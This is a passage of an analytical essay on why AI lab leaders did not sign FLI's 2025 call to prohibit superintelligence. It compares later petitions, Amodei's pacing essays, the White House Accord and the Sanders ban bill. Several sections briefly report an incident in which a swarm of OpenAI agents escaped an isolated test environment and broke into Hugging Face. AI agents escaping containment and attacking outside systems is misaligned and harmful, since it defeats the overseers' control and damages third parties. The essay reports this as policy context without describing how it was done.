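Tegmark attributes the missing signatures to race pressure. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the comparison in 2026. Suppose two labs can each race or slow down. Both would rather slow down together than race together, because the race is dangerous. But if the rival slows down, a lab does best by racing and taking the market, and if the rival races, slowing down means losing. So each lab races whatever the other does, and both end up worse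 off than if they had slowed down together. A rule binding both labs would solve the problem, so a leader in this position would ask governments for one, and would probably sign a call for a ban if his rivals did.

Race pressure explains why a lab won't stop alone, but it doesn't explain as well why the lab's chief executive wouldn't sign a call for everybody to stop, since signing doesn't slow down any training run. Zhang Peng signed, and Z.ai kept releasing models. But signing has other drawbacks. A chief executive who had told investors that superintelligence was his goal would be asking the government to forbid it, and lawyers could quote him in court. A leader under race pressure might therefore stay silent too. The larger these drawbacks were, the less his silence counts against Tegmark's explanation.

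### What a missing name is worth

With Bayes' rule, one can calculate how much a missing signature should change someone's mind. The calculation multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of a missing signature if that explanation were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%.

This example uses invented numbers and gives each of the four explanations a starting probability of 25%. A leader who thinks the risk is small never signs, nor does one who accepts the risk and wants to build anyway. A leader who thinks a ban is the wrong tool has a 1% chance of signing, and one under race pressure has a 10% chance.

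| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of not signing | After not signing | If he had signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the risk is small | 25% | 1 | 25.7% | 0% |
| Accepts the risk, builds anyway | 25% | 1 | 25.7% | 0% |
| Rejects this instrument | 25% | 0.99 | 25.4% | 9.1% |
| Race pressure | 25% | 0.9 | 23.1% | 90.9% |

For race pressure, 0.25 times 0.9 is 0.225. The products for the other rows are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2475, so the total is 0.9725, and 0.225 divided by 0.9725 is about 0.23. The missing signature lowers the probability of Tegmark's explanation only slightly, from 25% to 23%. A signature would have raised it to about 91%, since race pressure contributes 0.025 of the 0.0275 total chance that a leader signs.

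Almost no leader in the example signs, whatever they believe, so a missing signature is little evidence of a leader's beliefs. Tegmark had not expected the chief executives to sign, so their absence is also weak evidence.

The result is sensitive to the one-in-ten figure. If a leader under race pressure would have signed half the time, a missing signature would lower the probability of that explanation from 25% to 14%. The 91% figure is sensitive to assumptions too, since an executive could also sign for the publicity, as Meyer suspected in 2023. If leaders who think the risk is small and leaders who accept it each signed one time in a hundred, a signature would raise the probability of race pressure only to 77%.

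Under race pressure, each leader refuses to sign partly because he expects the others to refuse, so after one absence the other five add little evidence. If the same explanation fitted all six leaders and each had decided separately, the probability of race pressure would fall to about 15%.

The documents that the same people did sign are better evidence, because those documents called for different things. The earliest is the extinction statement of May 2023. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed this one sentence, which named a risk but demanded no particular action. Their signatures are hard to reconcile with the idea that they thought the risk was small, unless one agrees with Meyer that the warning was free advertising.

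### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the automation of AI research. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating it, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now.

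Far more lab employees signed this text than FLI's. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first evening has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. FLI had found 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its own list. The comparison is not quite fair, because nine months of alarming news came between the two counts and lab employees presumably find it easier to sign a text from their own industry. Still, a seventyfold difference suggests that employees' willingness to sign depended partly on what the text demanded.

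Lab leaders signed this time, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

Altman very probably didn't sign. The organisers evidently move prominent names up the list, since Legg and Sutskever were not near the top on the first evening but are in a later version with 1,386 signers. Altman's name is not among the 20 shown first, and neither are those of Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk. But Altman supported the request. According to Axios, he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI's role in the wording makes his support mean a little less, because a company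 is unlikely to help write a request that it strongly opposes.

The signers also wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. Tegmark gives the same explanation, and Amodei signed this text. OpenAI's Leo Gao, who had also signed FLI's statement, commented that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. These statements are good evidence that people at the labs feel race pressure, though a leader who simply wanted to build superintelligence would also find it convenient to cite that pressure.

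The signers disagree with FLI about what should follow. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want the option of a slowdown, with a third party to support it. In a comment beside his signature, Sutskever wrote that the effort must be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Dean Ball, who had called FLI's statement silly, signed as OpenAI's head of Strategic Futures. In 2025 he objected to the prohibition and to whoever would run it, so he is an actual example of someone who rejects a ban but accepts a milder measure.

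### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) went further than the July request, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped its isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

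He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law or other rules get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

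He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thought even a year or two more, if labs spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that he had separately told an interviewer that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027, citing safety concerns. Musk posted "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from public release, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

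These replies were warm but short. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Musk's qualification removes much of the plan's substance, since a lab that withholds a dangerous system from the public has still built it. Altman's promise was more concrete and committed OpenAI to something its staff and outsiders could check.

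So far the promise seems to have been kept only in part. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitments but reported, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the labs were not giving the evaluators full employee-like access, in order to protect trade secrets. Even evaluators with full access could only observe and report, because the promise doesn't let them stop a training run.

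Several critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial racing makes the danger worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that keeps every company in its current place benefits the leader. If Karpf was right that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, a freeze would have been worse for Altman than for Amodei, so Altman's agreement is better evidence of sincerity. But a freeze would also have protected both companies from competitors behind them.

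The essay also carried little risk in one respect, because no government was about to act on it. Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto. A leader who wanted credit for caution without the consequences could have written the same thing.

### The White House Accord

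On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

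The title is confusing for anyone who has just read FLI's statement, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The one-page text the six men agreed to covers the companies' frontier models, not systems that outperform all humans. It has four layers. The company monitors its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator does the same. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

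The signers also agreed to meet to set standards, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them conceding that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. But the agreement does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. As the text stands, a company could choose its own auditor, who would report to the company's board, and nobody outside the company could block a release.

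Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the agreement "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and sets no penalty for breaking it. Nautilus reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, noticed that it does not mention pacing. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), reported that Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

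The absence of pacing proves little about what Amodei or Brockman wanted. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, so one was hardly available, and a leader who wanted a binding halt might still have signed this as better than nothing. Companies had also signed similar documents long before the summer's incidents. In July 2023 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments on safety and security, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) describes.

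The Accord is missing names too. Altman didn't sign it, but that is not good evidence that he opposes internal controls, since Brockman signed for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House meeting but did not sign. They could have had principled reasons or practical ones, such as the number of guests.

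### The documents compared

| Document | Names a risk | Requests tools | Makes a promise | Accepts an outside veto | Lab leaders behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes, extinction | No | No | No | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | Yes, in the preamble | No | No | Yes, over development | Zhang Peng |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes, loss of control | Yes | No | No | Amodei, Sutskever, Pachocki, Legg, Zhao |
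| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Yes, loss of control and misuse | Asks for government help with coordination | Yes, embedded evaluators | Not in the promise | Amodei; Altman matched the promise |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Only by area, such as cyberattacks | No | Yes, controls and audits | No | Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Pichai, Brockman |

Only FLI's statement would let people outside the companies forbid them to develop something, and no leader of an American lab signed it. The other four let the company decide whether to build, at least until a government adopts the tools or the limits. This could mean that lab leaders will endorse anything short of a ban that others control.

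That conclusion is too harsh on some of the leaders who did not sign. By mid-July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a proposal for a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column compared the three. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of selling a model. Altman preferred an international forum that certifies countries and companies, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, with access to markets and frontier models as leverage.

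Amodei asked for an agency that could block releases, giving outsiders a veto. He may have expected it to burden his competitors more than Anthropic. Axios noted that the biggest labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, while startups would find it much harder. But Amodei kept asking for regulation even after the government had shown that it would use such a power against the leading labs. That summer, according to Nolan, Washington suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its own.

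In July he asked for a veto over releases, while FLI's statement calls for a prohibition on development. The difference matters in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where one of the models involved was an internal research system that OpenAI said it never intended to release. An agency that only approved releases would have had no reason to review it.

Amodei later moved closer to FLI on this point. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on how far AI may go in building its own successors. Such limits would control development from outside. On one reading, they would even cover a system that automates AI research, which the preamble of FLI's statement leaves out.

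Amodei, at least, accepts outside limits on releasing models and, more recently, on one way of building them. He hasn't accepted a rule that keeps building superintelligence illegal until scientists and the public agree to it. His plan lets development continue unless regulators find a reason to intervene, while FLI's would stop it until developers find a reason to resume. In September he wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", but FLI also wants the public to have a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

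The narrower conclusion is less certain for the others. Hassabis and Altman proposed weaker controls than Amodei did, and Zuckerberg's known support is mainly for the Accord, which he called a significant positive step.

### Whether they would accept a halt that bound everybody

Leaders who feel pressure to keep up with rivals and leaders who dislike a ban as a policy behave much the same in public. Both acknowledge the risk, refuse to stop alone and ask for coordination. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would want a halt that every rival, including China, had to obey.

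After the November essay, Mowshowitz wrote that if Amodei believes an indefinite pause would be desirable provided it included all relevant parties, he should say so. Mowshowitz presumed that Amodei would think a full pause bad even then. Scott Alexander had asked for an answer to roughly the same question.

The essay supports that guess. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. A worldwide halt that everyone obeyed would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. The benefits would still be lost or delayed, and the halt would seem unnecessary to him while he believed AI could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice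 the danger in time.

In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, Amodei prefers slowing down together to racing together, but he doesn't prefer stopping together to slowing down together. Tegmark's explanation is therefore right about him on speed. In January 2026, according to Quartz, Amodei also described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", which sounds much like the pressure Tegmark meant. But that pressure doesn't explain why he rejects the prohibition, because his stated reasons would remain if the pressure disappeared.

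There is less evidence about the other leaders. WYSO counted OpenAI's chief scientist among those who say that the race needs to slow down or stop, which requires coordination between companies and governments. This is the closest of the lab leaders' reported views to Tegmark's account. Altman took a milder position on a podcast, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. Musk signed a call for a pause in 2023, founded a new lab that year, and in 2026 agreed that the industry should go slower while doubting that research would. He may be building because of race pressure or because he accepts the risk, and his signatures are consistent with both.

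It is harder to rule out that Zuckerberg thinks the risk is small. He didn't sign the extinction statement, and no 2026 document with his name on it mentions loss of control in the sense that worries FLI. The closest is the Accord's clause about models that hack systems. However, his chief scientist wrote in a comment on the July petition that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

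Race pressure also does not always keep labs from pausing. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. This emergency pause after an accident is weak evidence about a permanent halt, but a lab in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not have stopped at all.

### Whether the leaders changed their minds

The documents from 2026 might not reflect what anyone thought in October 2025, because the Hugging Face attack and a sharp acceleration in AI research came in between. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Amodei wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compared studying them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought the situation was totally different.

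His position on slowing down changed. In January 2026 he considered it untenable to slow AI substantially. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and by September he wanted the whole industry to go slower. If the leaders did not sign in 2025 because they believed slowing down was impossible, their missing signatures would have been a poor guide to what they would sign a year later.

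His view of the danger had changed much less. In January, half a year before the attack, he was already warning that superhuman AI posed a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He didn't stay off FLI's list because he thought the risk trivial. At the time he wanted governments to begin with transparency laws that would make labs publish what they do about safety, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After the incidents he asked for much stronger rules but still rejected a halt, so his change of mind doesn't explain the missing signature.

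FLI's page was still displaying signatures in July 2026, so a leader who had come to support a prohibition could have added their name there. FLI would surely have publicized it.

### Whether vague wording put them off

Altman complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance, which is also true of FLI's 30-word statement, but he signed the extinction statement, which had no technical content. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though Nolan described its language as careful and "slightly vague". The Accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", as the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed out in Nautilus, but the heads of five companies signed it and Brockman signed for a sixth.

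Vagueness alone evidently doesn't deter the company leaders, but it may matter to them who decides what a vague term means. An executive could sensibly sign a vague promise and still refuse to support a vague ban. A company that promises "robust internal controls" without defining them decides for itself whether its controls are robust. If a ban doesn't define "development", a regulator or a court decides what the word covers, and might include the model a lab is training this month.

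This version of the objection is hard to distinguish from a rejection of prohibition itself. FLI could have tested it by offering the leaders a prohibition with a narrow definition and a named judge, along the lines of Mowshowitz's "proximate cause" reading, which would have removed the wording as an excuse. Amodei's November remark that a pause is undesirable suggests that he would have declined that too. Altman and Hassabis have said less against a halt, so the wording remains a possible reason they did not sign.

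## How campaigners used the statement and the missing names

At the launch, Tegmark told CBS News that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government "just steps in", a plan that did not depend on the executives' signatures. Over the following year, FLI incorporated the statement into a scorecard of AI companies and a second declaration, while other campaigners made similar demands in a bill and an online pledge.

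### Making the race shameful

Tegmark's idea of stigma follows from his view of race pressure. If competition keeps any lab from stopping alone, shaming one chief executive does little, because a successor would face the same rivals. He wanted the race itself to become disreputable, so that defending it would hurt politicians. Earlier disputes, he said, were mostly "the nerds versus the nerds". A senator can ignore a worried computer scientist more easily than a pastor, a retired admiral and a conservative broadcaster who all think the race is reckless.

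The companies showed little embarrassment at first. Suleyman's use of "humanist" to describe Microsoft's superintelligence project is at most a hint that "superintelligence" alone had begun to sound bad. Trump's order of September 2026 made the word harder to stigmatise, because federal agencies now use it in official documents for AI of any kind. This also creates a problem for campaigners, because a federal official might now take a ban on "super intelligence" to mean a ban on all AI.

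Politicians did begin to compete over AI safety, as the plan requires. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026 possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish proposals. But the statement was eleven months old by then, and the attack on Hugging Face had happened only two months before. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited AI agents that had escaped controlled environments when they asked their leaders that month to speed up AI oversight bills. These incidents are more likely than the statement to have caused the competition. The statement may have made it easier to respond to them, but Tegmark claims much more than that.

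### Grading companies on their signatures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded the missing signatures in its AI Safety Index, which first counted endorsements of the statement in the winter 2025 edition. The summer edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), kept endorsements as one of 37 indicators that seven outside experts used to judge nine companies.

Endorsement is one of ten indicators in a domain called Information Sharing. Others cover whether a company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions, whether it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and whether it answered FLI's survey. FLI doesn't assign weights to the indicators. Each reviewer gives a company one grade for the whole domain, and FLI averages those grades. The company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

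If the reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, the statement would count for one sixtieth of the overall score. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, so moving from the worst to the best mark on endorsement would raise the domain score by 0.43 and the overall score by about 0.07. Anthropic finished 0.38 ahead of OpenAI, so Altman's signature could not have closed the gap. A signature might have mattered near the bottom, where Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, and Zhang Peng's may have put Z.ai ahead.

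The reviewers seem to have given the signatures little more weight than this. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade among the nine companies, although none of its leaders had signed. Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed, received a D.

FLI graded companies on whether they had signed its own petition, which is a conflict of interest. It justified the indicator by writing that endorsement "publicly commits organizations and individuals to restraint at the highest capability frontier". But signing commits no one to restraint, because the statement asks for a prohibition and contains no promise about the signer's own conduct. Zhang could therefore sign it and go on releasing models.

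The indicator also fits badly in its domain. A company that published a careful explanation of why it opposes a prohibition would share more information than one whose chief executive signed without comment, but would score lower on this indicator. The domain includes other voluntary schemes, such as the safety commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but companies can join those without supporting a particular law. FLI does openly state what it counts, and a safety scorecard can reasonably consider whether a company accepts any outside limit on the most dangerous systems. It would have been fairer to ask each company when it would consider superintelligence safe enough to build and who should decide, and to grade the answers.

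FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But one reviewer, Stuart Russell, had signed the statement, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. FLI keeps individual grades confidential and not every reviewer graded every domain, so outsiders cannot tell whether either judged the signatures.

There is no sign that the indicator changed anyone's behaviour. No leader of a graded American company signed between the two editions. FLI's counts of staff signatures also stayed the same at all eight companies it had graded before. These firms have thousands of employees who come and go, so FLI probably carried the old figures over.

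The press was more interested in companies' broken promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' complaint that companies were "moving the goalposts" because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had adopted weaker pledges to pause. A broken promise is better evidence against a company than a missing signature, because the company set the standard itself.

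In the same edition, FLI criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for supporting an optional pause without defining what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. The criticism was fair, and Ball had made much the same complaint about the October statement.

### A few companies against the public

Campaigners also used the list to argue that a few companies want something most people oppose. The argument was easy to present because pastors and Nobel laureates had signed and the people building the technology had not. On the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, FLI's longer text of March 2026, the organisers published a poll of 1,004 likely voters under a heading that Americans chose human control over speed "by 8 to 1". In the poll, 80% chose keeping humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI.

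The 8 to 1 result exaggerates the conflict between the public and the labs, since Amodei, for one, had also asked for regulation. The industry was divided. Leading the Future, a political fund with billionaire backers, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on electing supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic, whose leaders had not signed the statement, gave $20 million to a group that backed candidates who favored AI safety rules. That was more than FLI planned to spend on its own advertising campaign that year.

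The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. So people may well tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence but not vote on the issue. Tegmark seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. He argues that child safety is the most promising political pressure point, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*. Governments would first require companies to test products for children before release, and could later extend the tests to larger risks.

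During 2026 campaigners began quoting the lab leaders, which served them better than pointing out that the leaders had not signed. In March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cited Musk, who had said in December that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. It also cited Hassabis, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and Amodei, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

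These quotations are stronger evidence of race pressure than the missing signatures, because each man said what held him back. They are weaker evidence that the men support any particular law, because none of the three endorsed FLI's prohibition, and it is easy to promise to stop if everyone else does when nobody expects that to happen.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

At the end of January 2026 FLI gathered about 90 political and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans. Nobody knew who else would be there until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives. (The article puts the meeting in early January, but FLI's copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates it to 26–28 January.)

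None of the guests the article describes came from an AI company. The Declaration they produced makes demands that company leaders would find hard to accept, including criminal penalties for some executives and a rule against companies having "undue influence" over their own regulators. A company name missing from the Declaration is therefore even weaker evidence than one missing from the statement, which made a single demand.

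One executive, Mustafa Suleyman, did sign. The organisers display his name beside Bengio's, Bannon's and Rice's at the top of the Declaration's website, so he is almost certainly the head of Microsoft's AI division. They give no date for his signature, and he may have signed well after March.

Suleyman's signature matters because the Declaration repeats the October statement's demand. One clause would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that "it can be done safely and controllably". Suleyman was one of the men whose absence reporters noticed in 2025, but he has now signed nearly the same words, so his absence from the first list was a poor guide to what he would sign. He is also an exception to the rule that American lab leaders support only texts that leave the decision to build with the companies.

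Suleyman's signature on the Declaration may still mean less than a signature on the October statement would have. The Declaration has many clauses, and he could have signed for the sake of a few. It opposes AI personhood, for example, and he had argued in 2025 that companies should not build AI that seems to be a person. Its prohibition is also slightly weaker. The October statement's "will be done" covers the builder's conduct, while a method that works on paper would satisfy the Declaration's "can be done". An executive who already runs a superintelligence team and trusts his own engineers could accept the Declaration's wording more easily.

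Other clauses fill gaps in the statement. The Declaration would forbid systems that can improve themselves without human control, which the preamble's definition of superintelligence does not cover. It would also require an independent overseer to review highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control before they are developed, with authority to prohibit them, but it does not name the overseer.

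The breadth of support for these clauses is uncertain. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America signed. The organisers' latest count includes about 300 other organisations. The AFL-CIO's technology institute supported only the "spirit" of the principles, affirmed the Declaration's five chapter headings and added its own demands about workers. Its statement does not mention superintelligence, so a group can belong to this coalition without having taken a position on the ban.

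### The advertising campaign

FLI had started advertising before it published the Declaration. On 9 February, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million on a campaign called Protect What's Human, beginning in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The campaign was meant to show how far politicians were "at odds with their constituents" on AI. In North Carolina, FLI spent $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements aimed at state lawmakers, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026).

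The advertisement Hardin quotes is about work and family. Its narrator praises the hands that built America and argues that machines feel no pride in their labour and cannot give children a moral upbringing. It does not mention superintelligence. The omission makes sense if the public ranks extinction last, but it also means that a lawmaker who responded to the advertisements would be more likely to vote for a rule on chatbots than for a ban on superintelligence.

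Several of the five states were already considering AI laws when the campaign began, so a new law there would not show that the advertisements worked. FLI's clearest success with a state government was in Florida, which was not among the five. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, directed state agencies in March to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This fits Tegmark's plan to start with children, but there is no sign yet of the later step from companions to superintelligence.

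### The Sanders bill

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, nearly three weeks after announcing it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would arguably have banned models already on sale. The release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, raised the threshold to an AI that "exceeds human cognitive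 performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The definition joins its two parts with "or", so the ban would cover any system that exceeded human performance in most domains, even one that people could reliably switch off. Common Dreams' description had left open whether the ban would cover a system like that.

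"Most domains" is close to the wording of FLI's 2025 press release and sets a lower threshold than the statement's preamble. It raises the same problem as Ball's imagined GPT-7, which might or might not count as superintelligent, depending on how a regulator divides knowledge into domains. The release doesn't specify whether "human" performance means that of a typical person or the best expert, and the ban would begin much earlier if it means a typical person. The part about disempowering humanity is closer to the test for a particular harm that Tegmark proposed in the debate.

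A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with scientists as advisers, would enforce the ban. It would monitor the most capable systems at every stage, including development, and approve them before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence from being built elsewhere.

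This answers Ball's main objection better than the statement did. The department would police other people's systems without a laboratory to build its own, which a permanent ban does not require. But it would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which implies that somebody might build one despite the ban. If campaigners are right that people could not control such a system, it would be very late to intervene by then.

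Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. They backed a stricter demand than FLI's, which included conditions for lifting the ban.

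The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again to revive it.

It is uncertain whether Sanders and Casar drew on FLI's statement. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, does not mention it. To support the ban, the office cited the summer's hacking incidents and quoted some of the messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another. It also cited promises from the companies. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and the sponsors wanted to hold them to this.

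Sanders knew FLI's work. His office had cited the 2023 pause letter in March, and The Philadelphia Inquirer listed him among the public figures who had endorsed the Declaration, which includes a clause on superintelligence. But the bill's ban omits FLI's two conditions, the most distinctive part of the statement. Sanders probably came across the idea of a prohibition through FLI, but the incidents better explain why he proposed one in September.

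### Team Human and the United Nations

In October 2026 a group of video creators launched a pledge called Team Human, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The signers "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". The organisers say the creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, though many people must be included several times because they subscribe to more than one channel. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, accounts for 83 million.

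Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* relies on the statement more openly than any other campaign after October 2025. It links to the statement and claims to join "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state". "Hundreds" is accurate only for all three groups combined. FLI counted five laureates in its launch announcement, and the most prominent head of state on its list, Mary Robinson, left the Irish presidency in 1997.

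Team Human also claims that the heads of all four leading AI companies are "publicly calling" for a slowdown. This overstates the position of Musk, who doubted that research would slow. In 2025 campaigners emphasized these leaders' refusal to sign, but a year later they cite them alongside the Nobel laureates in support of their cause, and argue that governments must act because no company can stop alone.

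Unlike signers of the 2025 statement, Americans who sign the pledge give a postcode so that the organisers can send their signature to their representative. Several thousand names from one district are harder for a member of Congress to ignore than a national total of 134,015. The creators' reasons vary as much as those of FLI's signers. Joseph's Machines cited the July hacking incident, Lindsay Nikole cited the environment, and Jenny Hoyos cited misinformation.

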